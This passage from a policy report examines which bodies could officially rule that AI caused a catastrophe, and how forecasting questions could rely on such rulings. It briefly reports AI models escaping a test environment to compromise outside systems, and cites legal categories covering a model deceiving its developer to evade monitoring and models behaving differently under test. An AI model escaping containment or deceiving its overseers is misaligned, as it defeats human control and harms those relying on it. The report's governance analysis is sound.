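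The cause is clearer here than in the other two events, because the developer attributed the intrusion to its own models. The disagreement is over how to classify the event. A security team could record it as a failure to contain software that was good at hacking, while Lieu's phrase suggests a model acting against its makers' wishes. The answer to a question about "loss of control" might depend on which description an official body adopted, and no official body had to adopt either. Lieu's office gives no estimate of the damage, so it would also be hard to tell whether the episode met a threshold in deaths or dollars.

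OpenAI was in effect the designating body, which made the announcement authoritative. But companies choose which incidents to disclose, so a forecaster can't estimate what share of incidents such announcements cover. California and New York require developers to report serious incidents to the state, but reports that stay confidential can't be used to resolve a public forecasting question.

### The EU's alerts and the institutes that test models

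The European Union has the most formal procedure. Under Article 90 of its Artificial Intelligence Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The panel doesn't need a request to do this, but it must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk". Those conditions depend on the model's capabilities, and the Act presumes that a model meets them if its developer used more than a set amount of computing power to train it.

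After an alert, the Commission may evaluate the model. It can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and it can fine a provider that does not comply.

An alert would be weak evidence of a catastrophe. The panel can issue one before anyone has come to harm, and on the second ground it doesn't need to identify a specific danger. Using alerts to resolve a question about a disaster would therefore produce a high rate of false designations, even though the panel would be acting as the law intends. Alerts would be likely to miss many disasters too, because they concern general-purpose models. A fatal mistake by a specialised system that runs a power grid might never reach the panel. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

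Article 90 does not require alerts to be published, so the panel may have sent alerts even though none is public. The Act does require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A forecasting site could easily check that list, but models are listed for their capabilities, even if they have never hurt anyone.

The EU's AI Office would probably learn of a disaster early. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares Chinese rules with those elsewhere, including the EU's voluntary code for developers. Companies that follow the code report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. The code does not treat such a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which makes companies more willing to send one. But a forecaster would still have to wait for someone to make a public finding.

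The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tests models, largely under voluntary agreements with developers. It has published some of its results, including a 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. No statute empowers it to declare an AI disaster or requires it to investigate one.

The Department of Commerce itself can do more. In June 2026 it used its export-control powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models. Such an order is formal and easy to verify, and officials might well issue one after a catastrophe. But they issued this one because of the models' hacking abilities, so a question that treated such an order as proof of a catastrophe would have wrongly resolved Yes in June.

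Britain's AI Security Institute has a similar position. It is a research organisation inside the government's science department, not a regulator. It tests models before and after release and publishes work such as *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It could say with some authority whether a model was capable of causing a particular disaster, which would be useful evidence but wouldn't establish that the model caused it.

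*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) recommends that governments give institutes of this kind a formal mandate to respond to crises, in addition to their current work of advising and monitoring risks. It also notes that private companies control most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. An institute investigating a disaster today would therefore depend heavily on cooperation from the company whose model was under suspicion.

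### The White House task force

The White House task force has the president's backing but a narrow job so far. It is carrying out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

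None of this gives the task force a procedure for ruling on an event. Auditors may one day be well placed to reconstruct what a model did, but they will work for the companies that hire them, and the accord is too new for anyone to know what they will publish. The White House could make an announcement after a disaster, but forecasters would then be predicting whether a president who had signed an agreement with a company would publicly blame its product. Past declarations of major disasters suggest how much politics can affect one person's decision.

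The accord's name creates a smaller problem. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but left the legal definition unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). A question that required a US agency to blame "artificial intelligence" in those words could therefore miss a finding that AI was responsible, while one about a disaster caused by "superintelligence" could resolve Yes even if the cause was a faulty chatbot.

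### China's four levels of severity

China grades emergencies after they happen, which is closer to what a forecaster needs. Zhang and colleagues explain that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. These sort incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and define four levels of severity. China's 2017 national plan for cybersecurity incidents also has four levels, with colour-coded warnings from blue to red.

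A question could ask whether Chinese authorities will assign the top level to an AI incident. The main difficulty is that this level might not indicate a catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and security failures, and do less about catastrophes. An incident could therefore get a severe grade for a large data leak or the spread of banned material, even if nobody died.

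It is also unclear who would publicly assign the grade. The guidelines, which are not binding law, tell companies that provide AI services how to prepare for emergencies, detect them and review their own response, so the first assessment would probably come from the company involved. A company or official who had allowed a top-level emergency would have strong reasons not to publicize it. There is no known public case of a top-level AI incident.

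China does offer a threshold that question writers could borrow. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as one that does as much harm as a major natural disaster, meaning at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. They match this to the top tier in China's relief plan for natural disasters and to the definition of catastrophic risk in a California law. A threshold with precedents in two legal systems is easier to defend than one that a forecasting site invents, though it doesn't address what caused the harm.

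### The UN panel and the OECD's "AI disaster"

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members assess research on the risks and benefits of AI and summarise it in an annual report, which is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Its remit excludes military uses. The panel could discuss a past disaster in an annual report, but it has no power to compel evidence, and forecasters might wait a year for a report that didn't resolve their question. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that no international institution, including the UN, yet appears well suited to handling a global AI crisis.

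The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has the best definition of an AI disaster. Its 2024 paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. A serious incident involves harm such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

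The Stafford Act has a similar condition, and the president decides whether it is met. The OECD doesn't assign that decision to anyone, so its definition leaves a lot of room for argument. For example, the Minab strike killed more than 150 people in one city, and an AI system contributed at least indirectly if Bloomberg's sources are right. A reader could reasonably call the strike an AI disaster under the OECD's wording, but another could reply that the war had disrupted the community and that the AI was incidental.

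The OECD also runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents. It is useful for finding candidate events and estimating how common they are, but it would add little as a resolution source because its entries are no more reliable about cause than the news reports they are based on.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Private evaluators have no legal authority, but some now have access to the models and to the people who build them, which is what an investigator needs most.

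On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

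OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR has shown that an embedded evaluator can be quick and critical. On November 5, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. By comparison, the NTSB took almost a year to investigate the Washington collision, which was fast by its standards.

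The same assessment shows the drawback of the arrangement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their own work. That may be a good reason, but it means outsiders cannot check the conclusion. The conclusion might be enough for a forecasting site, but traders who had lost money on it would be harder to satisfy, and they would have no public docket to look through, as they do after an NTSB investigation.

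The pressure to redact would be much greater after a catastrophe. US law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits, but no comparable rule protects a company from an evaluator's report. If METR wrote that a model had caused hundreds of deaths, the victims' lawyers would try to use the report in court. The company would have a strong motive to call the relevant logs confidential, argue that the event fell outside the agreed scope, or ask for a delay that ran past a question's resolution deadline.

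These limits multiply. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the responsible model comes from a company with an embedded evaluator, a 50% chance that the event falls within the agreed scope, and a 70% chance that the published version still states the cause. The inputs are illustrative, and each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Coverage is then:

s = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21

Suppose also that the evaluator has a 60% chance of publishing before the deadline (t = 0.6) and that the chance of a false designation is 1% (f = 0.01). A 3.9% forecast of a Yes would then correspond to a risk of about 25%, since (0.039 − 0.01) ÷ (0.21 × 0.6 − 0.01) = 0.25. The 0.21 could easily be lower, because anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no evaluator would see what it did. An evaluator can inspect Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but may have no right to inspect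 the hospital, bank or power company where the harm occurred.

### How the candidates rank

The table ranks the candidate bodies by how well they could resolve a question about an AI catastrophe. None is known to have ruled publicly that an AI system caused one.

| Candidate | Legal meaning | Need for a request | Time taken | Publication | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Embedded evaluators | Fairly good: can report what a model did | Mixed: free to act only within an agreed scope | Good: weeks, on one example | Mixed: redactions and delays | Mixed: access depends on the company |
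| 2. EU panel and AI Office | Poor: they judge a model's risk | Good: no request needed | Unknown | Mixed: must list models but not alerts | Fairly good |
| 3. UK AI Security Institute | Poor: no power to rule on events | Mixed: often needs a developer's cooperation | Unknown | Mixed: chooses what to publish | Fairly good |
| 4. US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Poor: no power to rule on events | Mixed: often needs a developer's cooperation | Unknown | Mixed: chooses what to publish | Mixed: its department also promotes US industry |
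| 5. Chinese authorities | Mixed: grade real incidents, but not only deadly ones | Good: no request needed | Unknown | Poor: no clear duty to announce a grade | Poor: a severe grade is embarrassing |
| 6. White House task force | Poor: oversees company commitments | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Poor: would be judging its own partners |
| 7. UN scientific panel | Poor: summarises research | Good: sets out its own findings | Poor: reports once a year | Good: a public report | Fairly good |
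| 8. OECD | Good definition, but nobody applies it | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure | Not applicable |

The columns leave out the checks on who decides, revision and survival because most of the candidates have too little history to score on them. Survival is a particular concern for the evaluators and the task force, because Anthropic and OpenAI entered their agreements voluntarily and could let them lapse, and a later president could abandon the accord.

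Embedded evaluators could already resolve a question about an incident at Anthropic or OpenAI similar to the one in July. The question could be whether METR or another named evaluator will publish a report by a certain date stating that one of the company's models left its test environment and compromised outside systems. It would need a short list of companies and a deadline at least several months after the event window, to allow for delays. It would measure a warning sign rather than a catastrophe, since a model can escape without killing anyone.

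EU decisions could resolve a question about regulation, such as whether the Commission will restrict a general-purpose model or make its provider withdraw it. Such a decision would be hard to hide from the model's users. It would also give some indication of how seriously regulators take a danger, but forecasters should not treat its probability as the probability of a disaster.

Older institutions are better placed than any of the eight to rule on physical or criminal harm. The NTSB can rule on the cause of a transport disaster, and the FBI can name the group behind a theft or a cyberattack. A large blackout would also lead to a technical inquiry. After the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, a joint task force took about eight months to publish its final report. The report described how failed alarm software had left operators unaware of the problem. But the two governments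 created the task force after the blackout, so a forecasting question written beforehand could not have named it.

No candidate body could rule on a military strike involving AI. The EU's AI Act and the UN panel both exclude military systems, and a developer may not know how an armed force used its model. The armed force decides whether to publish its own records.

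## What a purpose-built AI designating body would need

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several ways to stop a dangerous AI model, but none of the leading bills would require an official to declare that an AI catastrophe had happened. Stopping a model requires a judgement about what it might do, whereas settling a forecasting question requires someone to measure the harm from a past event and decide how far an AI system caused it. Outside AI, a US board that investigated cyberattacks, a British centre that grades them and the US Treasury, which is responsible for certifying terrorist attacks, have each attempted part of that job. Two of the three have produced usable rulings.

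### An accident board

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, partly modelled on the NTSB. Ten years later, the United States has no such board. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, had about 1,600 entries by July 2026, but it depends on published reports and cannot compel anyone to answer questions.

In aviation, separate bodies collect reports of mistakes and investigate accidents. NASA runs a confidential system in which pilots and controllers report mistakes, and regulators usually waive penalties for people who report promptly. The NTSB investigates accidents and can subpoena evidence. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would create only a reporting system. Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would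 have no power to subpoena records. A narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, has one sponsor and has been with a House committee since June 25, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require no deaths or damage: outsiders gaining access to a model's weights, a developer losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The fourth is harm from a "materialized catastrophic risk", which is close to what a forecaster wants to know about.

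The *FRONTIER Act* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk by its possible result. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property, and falls in share prices don't count. The model must "materially contribute" by giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Material contribution would be easier to establish than Carlini's "primary cause".

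None of the three events of 2026 that no authority has ruled on clearly meets the definition. The Binance theft was large enough, but people planned it, so it would qualify only if the hijacked AI tool had given them help with a cyber weapon that they could not have found elsewhere. The OpenAI models evaded control, but nobody has shown that they caused $1 billion of damage. The bill excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so someone would have to decide whether the strike on the school in Minab was lawful, and the White House and the UN mission disagree about that.

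This part of the bill could produce a designation with a small addition, a requirement that the Under Secretary publish a ruling on whether each reported incident met the definition. Forecasters would then have an official answer about both the size of the harm and the model's role. The definition would need fixing first. It covers only "foreseeable" risks, so a developer could argue that a disaster nobody had foreseen did not qualify. It also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which would exclude many specialised systems, such as one built to run a power grid.

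States could investigate too. California requires large developers to report serious incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from passing new laws on incident reporting, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. Opinion in Congress then shifted, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that none of the three main bills being considered in early December would override stronger state laws.

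The main argument for a state board is speed, since California could pass a law in 2027 while Congress was still negotiating. But a disaster could involve a Californian company, a hospital in Ohio and victims in several countries, and a state has limited means of getting evidence from outside its borders. Two state boards could also reach different conclusions, as Egypt and the NTSB did about EgyptAir flight 990.

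### An alarm on the WHO model

An AI body could instead borrow from the International Health Regulations, which let the WHO declare an emergency before anyone has established its cause. Governments would have to notify an international office soon after learning of a serious AI incident. A named official, advised by experts, could then declare an emergency and recommend measures such as disconnecting a model from critical systems.

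The declaration would be much faster than an accident investigation. But like the WHO's pandemic emergency, it could come before any disaster and might even prevent one.

Notification would also be harder to enforce for AI than for disease. Doctors in a neighbouring country can detect an outbreak that a government hides, but the best evidence of what a model did is usually on its developer's servers. Most leading developers are American or Chinese. The United States has left the WHO and rejected its amended regulations, so it seems unlikely to accept a similar duty to report on its AI companies.

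### Emergency powers before Congress

The main federal bills follow a third approach, in which a cabinet member can order a company to restrict or shut down a model. The table compares three of these bills. The FRONTIER column describes the bill as introduced in July.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce |
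| Determination | Developing, releasing or internally using a model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" | An AI system can cause catastrophic harm | A model poses a "serious and immediate danger" |
| Duty to publish | Yes for final orders, with redactions; no for provisional ones | None in the sponsors' summary | None in the sponsors' announcement |
| Status in early December 2026 | In committee since July 23; revised version announced November 19 | Introduced July 23; not law | Discussion draft |

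LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the July bill. Only Lori Trahan, a Democrat, formally backs the revised version. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that build their own successors. An order on that ground could concern the pace of a company's research, even if no accident had occurred.

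*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act's graduated response, which runs from a slowdown to a full shutdown. The Act would generally cover systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue", Hashim and Irwin reported in October in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026). According to the same article, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the White House task force on AI. Before shutting down a model, the Homeland Security Secretary would therefore have to consult the official who manages the administration's agreements with AI companies.

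The phrase "serious and immediate danger" comes from *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as it passed, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

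Senator Adam Schiff introduced a fourth bill, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, which would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A refusal would show what regulators feared about a model the public had never used.

California may act separately. In November, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state be able to order emergency shutdowns when a catastrophe is imminent. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations, starting in January.

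### Why a stop order is weak evidence of a catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act sets out the most detailed procedure. The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lapses after 45 days at most. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. While the provisional order is in force, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding with its facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

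Parts of this design would suit forecasters, because the finding is formal, uses a defined term and comes within weeks. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a forecasting site would only need to check for these orders. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

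Provisional orders are less useful because the Secretary must send them to congressional committees within three days but need not publish them. A company could spend six weeks under an order the public never learned about, and a question about "any emergency order" might resolve No even though one existed.

The larger difficulty is that an order concerns future risk. Suppose a model causes an industrial accident that kills 200 people, and its developer shuts it down the same afternoon. The bill defines an imminent risk as "present or impending". With the model switched off, the Secretary might reasonably find no such risk and issue no order, so a question about AI catastrophes would resolve No after a disaster four times the bill's threshold. If testers discovered that another model could design a dangerous virus, and the Secretary sensibly suspended it before anyone misused it, the question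 would resolve Yes even though nobody had been hurt.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government has already tried to copy the NTSB for digital disasters. President Joe Biden ordered the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its part-time members were senior officials and security experts from private companies.

The Board completed three reviews, covering a severe flaw in the widely used software Log4j; Lapsus$, a hacking group that included teenagers; and a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service in 2023. The Microsoft report was published in April 2024, about nine months after the intrusion became public. It concluded that the attack was preventable and criticised the company's security culture. These findings were much plainer than most official findings about a large company.

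In the same review, the Board depended heavily on Microsoft's cooperation. The hackers had used a stolen digital key, and in September 2023 Microsoft published a theory of how they had obtained it. Microsoft corrected that account only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board, which never learned how the key was stolen. The Board had no subpoena power, although the department had asked Congress to grant it, so a less willing company could have declined to answer.

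The Board could also avoid a subject it had been told to review. Biden's order told it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers broke into the networks of several federal agencies. The Board reviewed Log4j first and never published a review of SolarWinds. A forecaster who had read the order would have expected a ruling on SolarWinds and been wrong.

Members from industry gave the Board expertise but also brought conflicts of interest. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, which competes with Microsoft. Another member, Dmitri Alperovitch, therefore filled her role for the Microsoft review. Finding experts with no stake in the result would be at least as hard in AI, where a few companies employ many of the people who understand the largest models.

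On January 20, 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ended the membership of everyone on its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had penetrated American telephone companies. The investigation stopped, and by July 2026 the department had not appointed a new board. A forecasting question about the Board's findings on Salt Typhoon would have needed its fallback resolution rule within weeks of the investigation starting. The department could dismiss the members by memo because Congress had never written the Board into law.

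### The Cyber Monitoring Centre

Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre does a narrower job and has done it faster. Insurers backed its creation because they wanted an independent way to determine when a cyber event had become systemic, affecting many organisations at once. It began work publicly in February 2025 as a non-profit company with no official powers.

The centre considers events that could cost the British economy more than £100 million. A committee of experts then rates each one from 1 to 5, based on the financial loss and the number of British organisations affected. The table gives its first two rulings.

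| | Retail attacks | Jaguar Land Rover attack |
|---|---|---|
| First company announcement | April 22, 2025 | September 2, 2025 |
| Ruling | June 20, 2025 | October 22, 2025 |
| Days between them | 59 | 50 |
| Category | 2 | 3 |
| Estimated loss | £270 million to £440 million | £1.9 billion |
| Who was affected | Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and their partners | More than 5,000 organisations |

Both rulings came within two months, while the NTSB took a median of 20 months in the eight cases examined earlier. Because the ruling came so soon, the Jaguar Land Rover figure was an estimate that depended on when the carmaker's factories would return to full production, which nobody yet knew.

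The centre also had to decide what counted as one event, a decision that Manifold's question about AI-caused deaths leaves to its creator. It treated the attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op as a single event because they happened close together and used similar methods, and because one group had claimed both. It left out an attack on Harrods at about the same time because it had too little information about the cause and effects. The centre still had to use judgment despite having a published scale, but readers could see where it had done so.

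The centre has two gaps as a model for AI. Its scale measures financial loss and the organisations affected, so if an attack shut down hospitals and killed hundreds of people, the centre would grade it by the financial loss. The centre also does not investigate cause in the way an accident board does. It could have graded an AI-run attack as category 5, but the grade would not have shown how much the AI contributed.

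### Terrorism certification

Treasury's certification of a terrorist attack covers both the attack's size and its cause in one ruling, and there is still no public record that Treasury has certified any.

In April 2013, two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. President Barack Obama called the attack an act of terror the next day, but Treasury never certified it as one. With separate rulings on size and intent, insurers would have known which criterion the attack had failed to meet.

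Until 2015 the law also required both the Secretary of State and the Attorney General to concur before the Treasury Secretary could certify an attack, so any of the three could block certification. Congress then replaced the concurrence requirement with a duty to consult, but kept the rule that no court can review a decision to certify or not to certify. An AI body with the same structure might never rule, even if it had an excellent legal definition to apply.

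### Getting and understanding the evidence

The Cyber Safety Review Board's experience suggests that an AI body would need legal power to obtain evidence from both the developer and the organisation where the harm occurred. The developer would have the model, but a hospital or power company might have the only record of what its staff did with the model's advice.

Evidence can disappear quickly because companies routinely update models and delete logs. Of the bills, the AI Kill Switch Act addresses this problem best. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, it would require companies to preserve a model's weights and telemetry (the automatic record of what the model did) so that investigators could work out what had happened.

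With the exact model and its instructions, investigators could rerun the events that led to the disaster. Because a language model can respond differently to the same input, they would need many reruns, say a hundred, to show whether the fatal action was typical of the model or a rare lapse. They could also apply a but-for test by asking what would have happened if the model had given no answer. Reruns have limits, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently and nobody can recreate every detail of a crisis.

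The body would need people who had studied similar AI models before the disaster. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would gain that experience by testing models inside companies, but they would have a conflict of interest if they had approved the model that later failed. The body should therefore be able to borrow them as witnesses and technical staff, while people who had no part in the approval make the ruling. The NTSB's party system similarly excludes outside specialists from the final analysis.

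### Size first, cause later

The British centre works faster than the NTSB because it assesses the size of the harm, while the NTSB determines the cause. An AI body should issue a separate ruling on each. The ruling on size could be due 60 days after the event, which the centre has managed twice. The ruling on cause could be due within two years, a limit that six of the eight NTSB investigations would have met.

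Deadlines for a ruling should run from an event outside the body's control, such as a public health agency reporting 50 deaths. If they ran from the opening of an investigation, members could avoid an awkward case by never opening one. The body would also have to publish a ruling by those deadlines even if it was negative or undetermined, so that no one had to guess whether silence meant "no", "not yet" or a refusal to answer.

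Size rulings need a published scale that counts deaths and damage separately, since combining them in a single grade would hide a judgment about the dollar value of a life. Cause rulings also need a scale. NTSB findings are hard to use because they often list several causes without ranking them. The table shows what a cause scale might look like.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Main cause | The harm would not have happened without the AI system's action or output, and no other cause mattered more |
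| Contributing cause | The harm would not have happened without it, but another cause mattered more |
| Minor factor | The system made the harm worse or more likely |
| No role | The system did not affect the outcome |
| Undetermined | The evidence does not support any other grade |

Under this scale, the NTSB would have had to choose between the first two grades in the Mountain View case instead of joining the software's steering and the driver's inattention with "and". Homendy could fairly object that investigators who argue over blame may learn less about prevention. The designating body could address this by writing its safety recommendations first and grading the causes in a separate statement.

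Separate rulings would also improve the forecasts. Suppose forecasters give a 20% chance of an event at the top of the size scale, and a 15% chance that the body would name AI as the main cause of such an event. The combined probability is 0.20 × 0.15, or 3%. If it later rises to 6%, readers can see from the two estimates whether forecasters have become more worried about disasters in general or about AI.

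### Members whom a president cannot easily replace

A statute would protect the body from the kind of memo that ended the Cyber Safety Review Board, but it would not fully protect the members. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials, so a president could dismiss a member before an unwelcome vote.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act offers even less protection. It creates the Under Secretary for AI Security in one line of its definitions, lets the Commerce Secretary fill the post, and sets no fixed term. The Secretary can also overrule the Under Secretary on emergency orders.

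Congress could make dismissing members less useful instead of trying to prevent it. For example, the law could require the body to publish its staff's draft ruling on the due date if too few members remained to vote, so that dismissing members would not suppress the draft.

Another option is to put part of the work outside government. No president can dismiss the economists who date recessions or the experts at the Cyber Monitoring Centre. A private body couldn't compel a company to hand over logs, but measuring deaths and losses seldom requires that. A private centre could rule on the size of an event and leave its cause to a statutory board with subpoena power. If a president dismissed the board's members, forecasters would still have a ruling on size.

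### Objections and replies

Governments often keep their judgments about AI secret. As of mid-October, the Trump administration had still not released its framework for deciding which models companies may launch (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). Five Democratic senators had already complained that the standards for judging national security risk were opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*). A new designating body might be secretive too. The law could let it redact its evidence but require it to publish its grade, and the FRONTIER Act already requires the Secretary to describe and justify each redaction. Forecasters could then resolve a question, although people who lost money on it would have to trust a ruling they couldn't check.

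National security is a stronger objection, because an account of how a model helped someone build a weapon could help the next person do it. The body can avoid most of this danger by stating that the model contributed without saying how. Military disasters pose a different problem, because an armed force would resist any outside ruling on its targeting software. Even a well-designed civilian body would probably have no access to a case like Minab. The body should state this in its rules so that people don't mistake a missing ruling for a finding that AI played no part.

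Companies would still control much of the evidence, whatever the law required. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine them up to $2 million a day for violations, or $730 million over a year. That exceeds the annual revenue of the smallest company the bill covers, but one of the largest developers might pay it to keep damaging logs from the public. Fines would work better alongside a rule that let the body draw conclusions from a refusal to cooperate. Keeping the body's conclusions out of damages suits, as the law does for the NTSB, would also help. None of this would recover the logs of an open-weight model that someone ran on a private machine, and the right ruling in such a case might be "undetermined".

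The last objection is that the body would have too few cases to build a record. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance of at least one AI disaster by the end of 2050. If disasters arrive at random, that implies an average of about one over the period (−ln 0.38 ≈ 0.97). Forecasters could wait decades and learn almost nothing about how reliably the body rules.

The body could build a record by ruling on smaller incidents with the same staff, scales and deadlines. If it ruled on twenty out of twenty qualifying events, the method used earlier would give a 95% interval for coverage of 84% to almost 100%, compared with 40% to 99% after three out of three. Minor cases wouldn't reproduce the political pressure that follows a catastrophe, so forecasters should expect somewhat lower coverage after one. They would still learn whether the body meets its deadlines, whether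 companies hand over their logs, and how often its members are willing to name an AI system as the main cause.

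## Writing an AI catastrophe question around a designation

No organization officially designates AI catastrophes yet, so a question about one has to combine sources that each supply part of the answer. One workable design is to take the death toll from one official source and the cause from another, give investigators time to finish, and have a panel of judges decide if the investigators publish nothing. The question writer should settle these rules before forecasting opens, because Metaculus strongly discourages later changes.

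### The event or the designation

A question about a designation suits readers whose plans depend on the official act. An insurer whose contracts pay out when Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism needs a forecast of certification, even if certification is a poor measure of terrorism. For such cases, Metaculus suggests wording that ties the question to one source "regardless of publications by other sources". Without that wording, Metaculus administrators may replace a source they judge inadequate.

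People worried about AI disasters need a question about the event, with the designation used as evidence that it happened. The worst choice is a question with a title about whether AI will kill 100 people and criteria that mention only one agency's designation. Some forecasters will then predict the deaths and others the designation, so the average of their forecasts won't be a good estimate of either.

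### Size and cause

A death toll usually comes long before a finding of cause, so each needs its own source. A writer can put both conditions in one question or use what Metaculus calls a conditional pair. The "parent" question might be whether at least 100 people will die in an event that officials publicly link to an AI system, and the "child" question whether an investigator will name an AI system as a cause. Forecasters estimate the child's probability twice, once assuming that the parent resolves Yes and once assuming that it resolves No. Metaculus annuls the estimate whose assumption turns out to be false.

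The estimate that assumes a Yes is useful because it roughly measures whether forecasters expect an investigator to rule in time. But if no such disaster happens, Metaculus will annul that estimate without scoring it, so forecasters have less reason to work hard on it.

### Three dates

A question that relied only on investigators would need a resolution deadline about three years after the event window. Eighteen months is reasonable if a panel can take over. If a disaster were equally likely in any month of 2027 and 2028, and investigators worked at the speed of the NTSB in its eight prominent cases, about 78% of findings would arrive by the middle of 2030. Waiting the full three years would raise this to 93%, but forecasters might not learn the answer until the end of 2031. Findings on late disasters are the most likely to miss the shorter deadline. For a disaster on the last day of 2028,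 only three of the eight NTSB investigations would have been fast enough to meet it.

Forecasting should end when the event window closes. If it continued until 2030, later forecasts would reflect the progress of an inquiry instead of the danger from AI.

### The exact document

A Polymarket contract from November 2025 shows why a question writer must specify which version of a source counts. Traders had bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by November 15. The contract relied on an online map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, someone edited the map to show a false Russian advance just as the bet was resolving. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*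 reports that the edit had disappeared by the next morning, after Polymarket had paid the winners. The institute said nobody had authorised the edit, and it removed a researcher's name from its website.

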